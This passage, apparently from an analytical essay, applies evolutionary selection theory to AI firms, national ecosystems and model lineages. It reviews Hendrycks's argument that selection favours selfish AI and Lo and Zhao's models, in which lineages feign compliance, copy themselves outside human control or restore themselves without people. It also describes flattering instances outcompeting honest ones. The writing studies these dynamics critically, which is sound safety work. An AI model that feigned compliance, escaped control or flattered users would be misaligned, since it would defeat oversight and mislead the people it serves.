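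One firm might also absorb the whole economy, leaving no population of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs, such as finding suppliers and enforcing contracts, and that they grow when coordinating inside the firm costs less. Copies of one model could coordinate very easily, so Patel expects much larger firms. He asks whether the first firm to automate fully would absorb the economy, but thinks this isn't inevitable, because a firm that grows too large can lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses provide the outside check that Gwern describes. If only one firm remained, the between-firm term in the two-level equation would be zero. Selection would continue only inside the firm, for example if managers gave more computing power to the departments that performed best, as Patel suggests they might. Selecting departments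 separately would carry the same risk as William Muir's selection of individual hens.

It is also unclear whether the firm would be what evolves. In Patel's scenario, an owner copies a set of weights, their accompanying notes and an arrangement of roles. If two competing firms rented the same model, its weights couldn't explain why one did better. Patel expects industry-specific data and other intellectual property to set firms apart, since anyone could copy skilled labour. The firm would then be the interactor for several replicators, some of which its competitors share.

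Patel adds in a footnote that automation would worsen the old conflict of interest between executives and shareholders, because an AI chief executive would know nearly everything about the firm while shareholders would know roughly as much as they do now. Boudry's argument that AI is domesticated depends on people deciding what reproduces. If shareholders approved every new copy on the advice of the AI seeking it, people would formally still be deciding, but I doubt that this would reassure Boudry's critics.

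### Harré's equation for people and AI in firms

Between today's firms and Patel's there will be firms that employ both people and AI agents. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the Price equation to them. Write *w* for an agent's fitness and π for its performance. Average fitness times the change in average performance is then the sum of five parts:

1. the covariance of *w* and π between groups, such as teams or firms
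2. the covariance of *w* and π among the people in each group
3. the covariance of *w* and π among the AI agents in each group
4. the covariance of people's *w* with AI agents' π
5. the covariance of AI agents' *w* with people's π

The last two are new. The fourth would be positive if a firm promoted the managers whose AI assistants performed best, regardless of what the managers themselves contributed. The fifth would be positive if the firm bought more AI agents for its most talented staff.

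The equation has only covariance terms and no transmission term, so it leaves out what people learn and what developers change by retraining. Among the firms that Dosi and colleagues studied, change within firms made up by far the larger part of the total.

The algebra also works only if people and AI agents come in pairs, with each pair's *w* and π being the sum of its members'. Without pairing, the Price equation gives a different extra term, which depends on the gap between the average person and the average AI agent. Suppose a single firm starts with equal numbers of both, and every person has a performance of 10 and a fitness of 1, while every AI agent has a performance of 14 and a fitness of 3. Average performance rises from 12 to 13 as AI agents come to outnumber people three to one. Yet all five of Harré's terms are zero, because there is only one firm and everyone of the same type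 is identical. The equation therefore misses the replacement of people by AI, which is probably the change most readers would want it to capture.

Harré then asks which rules would spread among firms. The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in jail and a firm adds a penalty that grows with each player's record of defections. Without the penalty, cooperating adds a year to a player's sentence whatever the partner does, so cooperating becomes the better choice once the penalty for defecting exceeds a year. If each recorded defection adds 0.4 years, that happens at the third defection. Each set of rules has a fitness, which rises with the performance of the people and AI agents under it and with how well they complement each other, and falls with the cost of enforcement. Rules with above-average fitness spread. If strict supervision yields a performance of 10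 at a cost of 3, and light supervision yields 8 at a cost of 0.5, light supervision has the higher fitness, 7.5 against 7, even though people and AI agents behave better under the strict rules.

The case studies that accompany the model are qualitative. In one, Amazon's scheduling software gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. This complied with company policy and improved the measures the software was optimising, but absences and accidents increased, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. Harré treats this as selection against a bad set of rules. But Amazon survived and changed its practice, which would count as change within a firm in a productivity study. Evidence of selection between firms would be companies with such software losing business to companies without it.

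## National AI ecosystems

Selection between firms can act on a few dozen developers. Selection between countries has far fewer candidates, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and national ecosystems almost never give rise to new ones. The closest thing to descent may be Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998 and whose former staff went on to senior posts across the Chinese AI industry. If a country's fitness is the number of daughter ecosystems it produces, every country's fitness is roughly zero and selection has nothing to act on. But a country can still gain or lose a share of the world's AI use, and its conventions can spread abroad. Anthropologists faced the same problem with human societies, which also rarely reproduce, and some of them responded with the theory of cultural group selection.

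### Groups that differ by convention

Kinship can't account for the scale on which people cooperate with strangers. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain it with the theory that customs spread through the success of the groups that hold them. Migration undermines group selection on genes, but newcomers may adopt local customs by copying the majority or to avoid punishment by their neighbours, so a group can absorb many outsiders without losing its conventions.

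One example comes from southern Sudan, where the Nuer and the Dinka both kept cattle. The Nuer's marriage payments tied people into larger tribes, which could field larger forces, and in the 19th and early 20th centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly against the Dinka. Many Dinka families survived and became Nuer, so Nuer customs spread much further than Nuer genes.

Conquest is only one of the routes by which a successful group's conventions can spread.

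| Route | Human societies | National AI ecosystems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | The Nuer take over Dinka land | No leading ecosystem has disappeared |
| Migration | Refugees from a defeated clan join another and adopt its customs | Researchers change countries, and companies switch to foreign models |
| Imitation | Weaker societies copy the weapons and institutions of stronger ones | Developers copy foreign methods, and governments copy foreign policies |

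The theory of cultural group selection requires conventions that people pass on faithfully, that differ between groups, and that make some groups more successful than others. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* uses a looser definition, in which groups must differ in some shared state and those states must spread unequally. The lobstering gangs also show that how a practice spreads depends on whether other groups can see it. A gang can see the radio antennas on its neighbours' boats and copy them, but it can't see a good bookkeeping system, which may spread only if gangs without one tend to fold. Similarly, AI laboratories can copy a published training method, but a laboratory's private procedure for halting a dangerous training run may spread only if laboratories without one tend to fail.

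There is decent evidence that conventions are inherited and that they differ between groups. Across 277 African societies, customs of family and kinship followed ancestry closely, while house types often resembled those of the neighbours. In surveys of present-day political, ethnic and religious groups, differences between groups account for more than 1% of the variance in beliefs, and for some beliefs more than 60%. Under the variance condition, a share of 1% means that a custom that helps the group spreads only if the benefit is more than 100 times the loss to the individual. At 60%, the benefit need only be 1.7 times the loss. Adrian Bell and colleagues found in 2009 that neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes, which is the main reason for thinking that group selection works better on culture than on genes.

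Showing that a particular custom caused a group's success is hard. In *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, Barclay and Krupp (2016) accept that cultural group selection is plausible but object that its proponents haven't demonstrated it for any trait. Proponents would have to show that cultural transmission produced the trait and that the trait directly caused the difference in the groups' success. Santana and colleagues (2016) add that unsuccessful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's customs, and that group selection may not explain which ones.

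Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, considers it beyond dispute that large, organised societies with better technology have repeatedly displaced smaller ones. But Smith finds little support for the idea that people blindly copy the majority. In experiments they mostly copy whoever earns the most, which often makes them less cooperative towards their own group. Stated norms can also be a poor guide to conduct. Mukogodo parents in Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. A country's published AI principles may also be a poor guide to what it does.

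Versions of the theory that rely on punishment fit national ecosystems better than versions that rely on conformity. Developers can obey their country's laws without agreeing with them, so the law can keep practices uniform within a country and different between countries.

### The pace in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of warfare between New Guinea clans to estimate how fast cultural group selection works. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* gives the proportion of clans that died out in a 25-year generation as 1.6% to 31.3% across ethnic groups, with a median of 16.7%. These clans died out as social groups, since most members of a defeated clan survived and scattered to other clans. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom that benefits its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread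 to most groups.

A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose that only clans without the custom die out, that 16.7% of them do each generation, and that surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Going from 10% of clans to 90% takes about 24 generations, or 600 years. At the highest recorded extinction rate it would take about 300 years, and at the lowest about 6,800.

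The calculation assumes that the custom alone decides which clans survive. Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea cases contain little information about which customs selection might have favoured. The figure of 500 to 1,000 years is therefore an estimate of how fast selection could spread a custom, not an observed rate.

The pace also depends on the size of the group. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so whole language groups have rarely died out, even when their clans did. Turchin uses this to explain why constant warfare produced no large states there. Clans fought neighbours who shared their language and most of their customs, so the fighting did little to select between cultures.

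Similarly, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers compete fiercely with one another, and their models can rise and fall in weeks, while the national ecosystem they belong to persists. If a generation is one of Lo and Zhao's training cycles, which last three months to a year, 24 generations would take 6 to 24 years. That estimate would apply to countries only if a sixth of the ecosystems that lacked some useful convention collapsed in every cycle, but there are so few ecosystems that even one collapse would be unusual.

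*Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) presents a mathematical model in which people copy successful neighbours, including some from other groups. In the model, norms that help the group can spread quickly without any group collapsing, and useful norms that arose in different groups can end up combined in one. Imitation is probably a better model for AI than collapse, because developers can read a foreign competitor's paper on the day it appears.

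### What separates the two ecosystems and what mixes them

The clearest difference between the American and Chinese ecosystems is whether developers publish the weights of their strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have published theirs. But Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025.

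Countries also differ in their access to chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the terms several times. Chinese developers have worked with weaker Nvidia chips and with domestic ones such as Huawei's, which gives them a strong reason to design models that need less compute to train and run.

Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The United States has no equivalent national rule. The Chinese rule applies to services, not to downloaded models, so an American company that downloads a Chinese model doesn't have to follow the rule. But the model may keep behavior that its developer trained into it to comply.

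Several channels work against these differences:

- **Published methods.** Chinese developers build on Google's transformer, and American researchers use training methods that DeepSeek has published.
- **Open weights.** Developers in one country can continue the training of models from another.
- **Distillation.** In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. The same month, DeepSeek released small models that it had distilled from its own R1 into Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so some of them had a Chinese teacher and an American base.
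- **Staff.** Many researchers at American laboratories took their first degrees in China, and some return. Yonghui Wu, for example, left Google in 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance.

These channels carry some traits much better than others. A researcher can take a training method to Beijing, but not Google's computing budget or American law. When a model crosses the border, its new owner can fine-tune it to follow local customs, much as the refugee who joins another clan learns that clan's customs. But the model is copied, so the exporting country does not lose it.

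### Chinese and American open models in 2026

China is ahead by most counts of open models. Long Yue (2026), in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites Hugging Face's spring report, in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the platform, more than American ones. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the main figures from Hugging Face's summer report, which covers the first seven months of the year. Its title, which translates as "In the past seven months, American open models copied China's homework", accurately conveys the tone.

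| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest new open model each month, January to July | 754 billion to 2.78 trillion weights | Under 130 billion weights in five of the seven months, counting original models only |
| Use on OpenRouter, August 3–9 | 34.25 trillion tokens | 9.17 trillion tokens |
| Change in that use from the week before | +22% | +109% |

The two American exceptions in the first row were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion weights, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion. Most of the other American open models with more than 100 billion weights were Chinese models that American companies had fine-tuned, quantised, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the period, many of them tuned to show what their hardware can do.

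Models adapted in one country from another country's models make it hard to say how large each national ecosystem is. When AMD converts a Chinese model to run on its chips, a count by publisher adds the converted model to the American total, and a count by ancestry adds it to the Chinese total. Small models also dominate download totals. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights have received 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion have received 1%.

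The last two rows of the table come from *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. OpenRouter is a service through which developers can use many companies' models, and a token is a word or part of a word. The article emphasises China's lead, but its growth figures imply that the Chinese share of the two countries' combined use fell from about 87% to 79% in one week. If fitness is growth in share, American models were the fitter group that week, although they were used much less. OpenRouter's figures also leave out most use of closed American models, because customers usually buy those directly from the developer.

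Even if the Chinese lead in open models is real and lasts, it would be very hard to say which Chinese convention produced it. With only two countries to compare, every trait on which they differ correlates perfectly with success, positively or negatively. Open weights, state censorship and a shortage of chips would all correlate equally well, so the comparison would not meet Barclay and Krupp's requirement to demonstrate a cause.

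Price is a good candidate for the trait under selection. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes the American strategy as a bet on frontier models that may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Long cites a June report by analysts at the bank UBS, who found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, and describes companies sending simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese ones. If price drives adoption, then foreign users are choosing low prices, and the models' other traits are spreading by hitchhiking.

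### How barriers change selection

Mixing shrinks the differences between countries, as it does between firms. Suppose 80% of Chinese developers and 20% of American ones follow a practice, so that the between-country share of the variance is 0.36. If the practice has the same costs and benefits as cooperation at developers A and B, the threshold is 0.2. If developers in both countries replace a fifth of their practices every year with the average of the two, the share falls to 0.23 after one year and 0.15 after two. If barriers reduce the fraction replaced each year to a twentieth, the share stays above the threshold for five years.

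Export controls, however, restrict the flow of chips but not of papers or weights. They help preserve differences that depend on computing power, such as the Chinese emphasis on cheap models. They do much less to preserve differences in how models respond to harmful requests, so long as American companies download Chinese weights and Chinese developers train on American outputs.

Barriers can also weaken selection by keeping groups from competing. Turchin contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests, where hundreds of small language groups survived side by side, with the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers spread in turn across thousands of kilometres. If every government banned foreign AI, each national ecosystem would be similarly protected from its rivals. Selection between countries should be strongest where products cross borders easily but conventions do not.

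Open models can spread largely without the national ecosystem that produced them, because the weights can be copied abroad while the laws, chips and investors stay at home. But their success abroad may do little for the country that made them. An American company can run a downloaded copy of Qwen on American servers without paying Alibaba. The lineage gains a copy, and the Chinese ecosystem gains perhaps some influence and future customers. Closed models' success abroad is more closely tied to their home ecosystem, since each foreign subscription helps pay for the developer's next training run.

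### Selection by growth

In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) writes that one entity can be fitter than another through survival, growth or reproduction, and takes examples from the biologist Daniel McShea. A single-celled organism that can lie dormant for long periods outlasts its competitors. A clonal aspen, like the grove in Utah, replaces its neighbours by spreading faster. Most animals succeed by leaving more offspring. McShea thinks human societies evolve mainly by persisting and growing, and national AI ecosystems do too.

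On this account, growth is a form of selection, but it produces very little adaptation. Complex adaptations come from reproduction with many offspring, because each generation tries out many variants at once and selection can add one improvement to another. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a related objection to cultural group selection among foragers, whose communities had few competitors and slow turnover. Counting population growth and immigration as fitness would speed up selection, but Sterelny regards these as growth rather than reproduction, since a large tree isn't fitter just because it has more cells.

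Defenders of cultural group selection can reply that conventions can spread by imitation, without groups reproducing. Imitation does explain how a good practice spreads, but it doesn't make the country the thing that accumulates adaptations, because imitators take practices one at a time and combine them with their own. Nejad Kourki leaves room for the weaker claim that societies have interests in growing, even if they have none in reproducing, and that these interests may help explain how they behave. Governments that subsidise chip factories or restrict exports seem to act on such interests.

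Selection between countries could therefore make an existing convention more common. If countries with open models kept gaining users, a larger share of the world's AI would be open, even if no government changed its policy. But this kind of selection could not build a detailed system of safety testing by trial and error, for the same reason that bankruptcies can't design a firm. If one of two ecosystems completely displaced the other, the outcome would provide one bit of information about which conventions work, and no second ecosystem would remain for further comparisons.

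Any cooperation that such competition did favour would probably stop at the border. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid other ethnic groups for cattle in parties that average 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and they punish cowards. When researchers described raids to them, they strongly approved of warriors who took animals from another people but condemned those who took animals from other Turkana, even though their own territory would have shared the spoils in both cases.

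## Whether selection favours systems that help people

The Turkana's loyalty to one another does not protect the people they raid. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that chimpanzees likewise help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. If competition between groups made AI systems cooperative, Hendrycks would expect them to cooperate with one another and treat people as a rival group.

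This is one step in the best-known argument that selection will turn AI against people. Boudry, the most persistent critic of that argument, still takes it more seriously than the usual argument for dangerous AI, which is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says the usual argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in software as in living things.

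### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour.
3. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature won't make AI systems altruistic towards people.
4. Competition will be too strong for people to breed the selfishness out.

On the first step, Hendrycks expects variation because users will want agents for different jobs and set them different limits. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might only tell it to avoid getting caught. Inheritance can work by copying, imitation, or reusing data and designs in a new model. Fitness will differ because people copy and keep some systems more than others. For example, a company is less likely to switch off a system that its daily operations depend on.

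These examples meet the conditions, but they involve different units: weights, behaviour and training recipes. The two companies' agents may run on the same weights, and then selection between them acts only on their instructions.

### Selfish information and obliging instances

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. By this definition, an AI system that automates a job and leaves the worker unemployed is selfish even if it has no concept of a worker.

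Hendrycks's paper often takes an "information-centered view". A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because the queen and the other workers survive and carry much of the same information. For the same reason, Hendrycks calls AI systems selfish if they are kind to one another but not to people. The website of Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, goes further, stating that information is the level of selection relevant to AI and that selection there will tend to produce selfish behaviour, because that level has nothing like the kinship that makes organisms altruistic.

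The claim that selection favours selfish information is close to being true by definition, and it tells us little about how AI will treat people. Any information that becomes common has spread at the expense of rival information. In a dog breed, genes for meekness displace genes for aggression, and the breeder benefits. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cunning manipulators that use floppy ears to trick people into copying them. They consider this description misleading rather than false, because genes are selfish in this sense in tame and wild animals alike. Hendrycks can conclude that AI will harm people only if individual AIs are selfish, and selfish information doesn't guarantee that.

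A lineage could therefore spread at its rivals' expense through instances that only do what their users ask. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, considers this the normal case for language models. Evolution has given organisms drives that help them stay alive. Language models produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen sees no source for a drive to dominate. If this is right, power-hungry agents drop out of the argument, but a system that puts people out of work can still be selfish without intending it.

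A docile model that does what people want may still be bad for them, for example if it is flattering or addictive. Hendrycks lists both usefulness and the appearance of usefulness among the traits likely to spread. People who train a model by rating its answers reward what they believe to be true, so when they are wrong, they reward errors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also warns of a "survival of the most addictive" dynamic.

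### Altruism and its limits

Hendrycks works through the main explanations of altruism and finds that each one leaves people out.

- **Reciprocity** lasts only while people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return.
- **Kin selection** favours relatives, and people are more closely related to cows than to AI. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, but the conclusion stands, since no benefit is large enough when relatedness is zero.)
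- **Group selection** would favour mixed groups of people and AI only if the people made them more effective than groups of AI alone.
- **Moral reasoning** would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, if they are good for people, and if AI systems act on them. Selection would also work against a system that gave up copies for its principles.

The case against group selection depends on what the group is. Hendrycks considers groups of AI systems that people might or might not join. But the groups that compete today are firms and countries, which already contain people, and a firm's AI agents could be selected for helping its staff. Hendrycks's objection will apply to firms and countries if people stop contributing to their success.

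Whether reciprocity favours helpful systems also depends on the unit of selection, because the reward has to reach whatever carries the helpful disposition. A developer may instead spend a popular model's revenue on an unrelated model.

Hendrycks is more hopeful about shared information in later work. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an AI should value each being's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the AI's own pattern of information that being carries. When several beings carry the same piece, they split the credit for it. Suppose the pattern consists of 100 equally informative pieces, and ten of them are memories of working with one person, which only the AI and that person have. The person gets half the credit for those ten pieces, so their weight is 5%. If the developer copies the memories to 98 more instances, 100 carriers share the credit and the person's weight drops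 to 0.1%. This is why Hendrycks regards privacy and personalisation as safety measures.

The proposal concerns what an AI would have reason to care about, not what selection favours. A person who shares an AI's memories doesn't carry its disposition to help, so by Hamilton's rule selection still doesn't favour helping that person without a return.

### Competition and the breeder

In the fourth step, Hendrycks responds to the domestication argument, which holds that people choose what AI becomes just as they choose what dogs become. He argues that developers choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

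This moves selection from models to firms. A developer that selected its models for safety at the cost of performance would lose market share to one that didn't. But the productivity studies suggest that markets select only weakly among firms, and that firms mostly change from within. The evidence therefore supports Hendrycks's step better as a claim about how firms react to pressure than about which firms survive.

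### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao model reciprocity with the lineage as the unit of selection. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance takes one of two actions. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more instances. Either may have earned its resources from paying customers, so a self-directed instance can still be polite to them.

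In each cycle, a failure such as a fault in shared weights or a loss of power hits all instances at once with probability *p*. After a failure, an instance has successors only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The targeting accuracy, *s*, is 50% if people don't distinguish between the two and 100% if they never make a mistake.

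Suppose first that people do not distinguish between aligned and self-directed lineages, but that the services make people richer and better able to restore AI of every kind. All lineages benefit equally, but only the aligned ones give up growth to provide the services. If alignment reduces a lineage's reproduction by 10% per normal cycle, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed rival falls to a tenth of its starting value in 22 cycles, however much the aligned lineage has helped people.

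Now suppose that people restore only aligned instances, that no lineage can restore itself, and that one cycle in 50 has a failure. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage survives every failure but gives up 10% in each normal cycle. The table shows the relative sizes of lineages that started equal, after 49 normal cycles and one failure.

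| Share of instances that are aligned | Copies in a normal cycle, compared with a self-directed lineage | Share restored after a failure | Final size (largest = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 82 |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 100 |
| 30% | 97% | 30% | 91 |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 8 |

Helping people works here like an insurance policy, and selection favours the lineage that buys the right amount. Lo and Zhao's general formula for the best aligned share is

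*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a*/*r*

where *r* is 2*s* − 1 and *a* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is 20% in the example. The second subtracts for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the third for restoration that the lineage can manage alone.

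With the same *p* of 2% and *c* of 10%, the formula gives two thresholds. Without self-restoration, selection favours some alignment only if people target with more than about 85.5% accuracy. At 90% accuracy the best share is about 8%. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours no alignment once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of people's capacity. Selection can therefore stop favouring systems that help people while the lineage still depends on people for most of its recovery.

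Rewards in normal times can promote alignment much more effectively than restoration alone. If people targeted rewards with 90% accuracy, letting each recipient make 12.5% more copies would offset the 10% reduction in copying caused by alignment, and selection would favour full alignment.

As with the faulty software updates, a mixture protects the lineage only if its instances choose separately. If they all act alike, the limit on self-restoration in the example falls from 20% of people's capacity to about 0.6% under Lo and Zhao's formula.

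Lo and Zhao treat the people who do the restoring as one population, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out selection by AI developers. After most failures, the developer would do the restoring, and it would probably start with the services that earn the most. It could identify those services very accurately and still do no better than chance at rewarding instances that helped the public.

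### How the incentive disappears

A lineage could use resources for its own recovery instead of for helping people. Lo and Zhao find that selection switches abruptly from favouring help for people to favouring self-protection when self-protection becomes the less resource-intensive way to insure against failure. In one of their cases, with a failure every 20 cycles and 95% targeting accuracy, the best aligned share is about 45% just below the switching point and zero just above it. The lineage gives up about 4.5% of its resources on either side of that point, but people benefit only below it.

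Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore a fixed number of instances, they target perfectly, and a lineage's own capacity starts at 2.5% of theirs. In the running example, the best aligned share is 17.6%. When the number of instances quadruples, each instance's share of human help falls to a quarter of what it was, and the best aligned share falls to 10.2%. It reaches zero when the population has grown slightly more than eightfold. The loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures occasionally shrink the AI population and alignment can return.

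People may also stop targeting. Finding out which systems have behaved well takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits of alignment, those who make the effort do worse than those who don't. In the running example, selection favours alignment only if at least 71% of the decisions about restoration come from people who judge perfectly, assuming the rest choose at random. Below that level, the remaining careful people gain nothing from their effort and have less reason to continue. Lo and Zhao model this as selection between inherited types of people over many human generations. Companies could abandon careful checks much faster by copying competitors that skip them. A government that paid for the checks out of taxes would remove the advantage of skipping them.

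### Penalties and apparent compliance

While people still control deployment, they can also punish self-directed systems by letting them make fewer copies. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of lineage under this penalty: one that is self-directed, one that complies, one that makes itself look compliant, and one that copies itself where people have no control. Complying reduces growth by 10%, looking compliant by 15%, and copying outside human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge the self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table gives each kind's growth compared with an unpunished self-directed lineage.

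| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks compliant | Escapes control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% fewer copies | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% fewer copies | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% fewer copies | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty leaves self-direction advantageous, but a very strong one also hurts honest systems, because evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake, while impostors give up some fitness to avoid punishment altogether. Selection favours genuine compliance only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Better evaluation widens this range at both ends, which makes it a safer response to failure than harsher punishment. In Harris's model, by contrast, deception raises a system's fitness directly, so it spreads even without a penalty.

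Compliance may not last after control ends. If people don't distinguish between systems and alignment reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per cycle, the ratio of the fully aligned lineage to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation. Control could also erode. The rarer AI failures become, the less people gain from being able to manage without AI, and without that ability they can't credibly threaten to withdraw a system they depend on.

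### When some help is too little

The aligned share of activity that is best for a lineage may be too small to benefit people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If a unit of self-directed activity does half as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, more than a third of activity must be aligned for people to gain. In the running example, selection supports an aligned share of at most a fifth. If each aligned unit does 2 points of good and each self-directed unit does 1 point of harm, ten units of activity at that share do 4 points of good and 8 of harm, a net loss of 4.

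Whether this eventually eliminates people depends on whether AI can grow without them. If it can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer instances, the next failures reduce the AI population, and people recover. If AI can outgrow people unaided, human decline and falling alignment reinforce each other. Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation, which helped people by slowing the growth of AI, while one unsuccessful run had only one failure in that generation.

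Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from wide ranges, and selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them. When they added a reward that let recipients make 20% more copies in normal times, the figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how often failures on this scale happen or how much of a disadvantage alignment is. The difference between them is more informative, and it suggests that rewarding good behaviour continuously works better than rewarding it only in an emergency.

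### Inside and outside the group

The example of developers A and B shows why help for outsiders is different from cooperation. Suppose their cooperative instances stop maintaining tools for their colleagues and instead run a free public service, which reduces their own copying by the same amount. Each cooperator now leaves 0.8 copies and every other instance leaves one, whichever developer runs it. The cooperative share falls from 50% to 44.4%, although cooperators are still concentrated at A. The Price equation counts only the success of the population's members, so it leaves out the public's gain.

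If the public paid each developer in proportion to its service, and an instance gained as many copies from those payments as it did from shared tools in the original example, the share would again rise to 52.9%. Selection can therefore favour helping outsiders, but only if what they do in return benefits the group that helped.

Mutual dependence can make helping automatic. Hendrycks gives the example of corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material the algae produce. He doubts that people can offer advanced AI anything comparable. He expects that people would have to design the dependence into AI systems, and that the systems might eventually evolve a way around it.

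Who counts as an outsider depends on the unit of selection. For each unit, the table shows what one would expect if selection acted mainly on that unit and people did not deliberately select for something else.

| Main unit | Favoured inside the group | Expected treatment of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance, inheriting notes and prompts | Finishing the task, cheating that nobody notices, and helping other instances only when they share a score | Pleasing whoever decides which notes and prompts to reuse |
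| Lineage of weights | Helping copies, and sabotaging rivals if the lineage is dominant | Obliging paying users, and serving the public only if people reward it accurately |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Low cost and ease of modification | Serving whoever modifies the model, including against others |
| Training recipe | Methods that score well and that other developers can copy | Helping as far as the tests measure it, and otherwise looking helpful |
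| Firm | Loyalty of staff and AI agents to the firm | Good service to customers, with costs shifted to third parties unless regulators prevent it |
| National ecosystem | AI that suits the country's industry, army and laws | Benefits for citizens who add to the country's strength, and for foreigners who are customers or allies |
| Information | Whatever gets copied | No prediction until one knows who does the copying and why |

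The same behaviour can succeed at one level and fail at another. Suppose a model warns a customer against a plan the customer loves. If the developer selects instances by customers' immediate ratings, an instance that flatters the customer beats one that gives the warning. The honest lineage can still win if customers judge their AI by how plans turn out, and if they find out before the developer chooses its next model. But if the plan would enrich the customer at the expense of people in another country, neither the customer nor the customer's government has a reason to reward the warning. Selection would favour the warning only if the people abroad could sue, tax or boycott the developer whose model kept quiet.

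## Experiments with selection among language-model agents

Lo and Zhao's results depend on assumed numbers. Since 2024 several research teams have studied selection more directly by making language-model agents compete, copying the ones that do well, and recording which behaviour spreads. In nearly all of these experiments the weights stay fixed and only the agents' written instructions evolve.

### A donor game over ten generations

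Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units of a resource each. In every round they paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if all give freely, but each agent does best by keeping its units and collecting others' gifts. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it. But donors could see what a recipient had last given, and what up to two earlier donors in the chain had given, so a generous agent could earn a good reputation.

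Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence before play began, and the strategies varied. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

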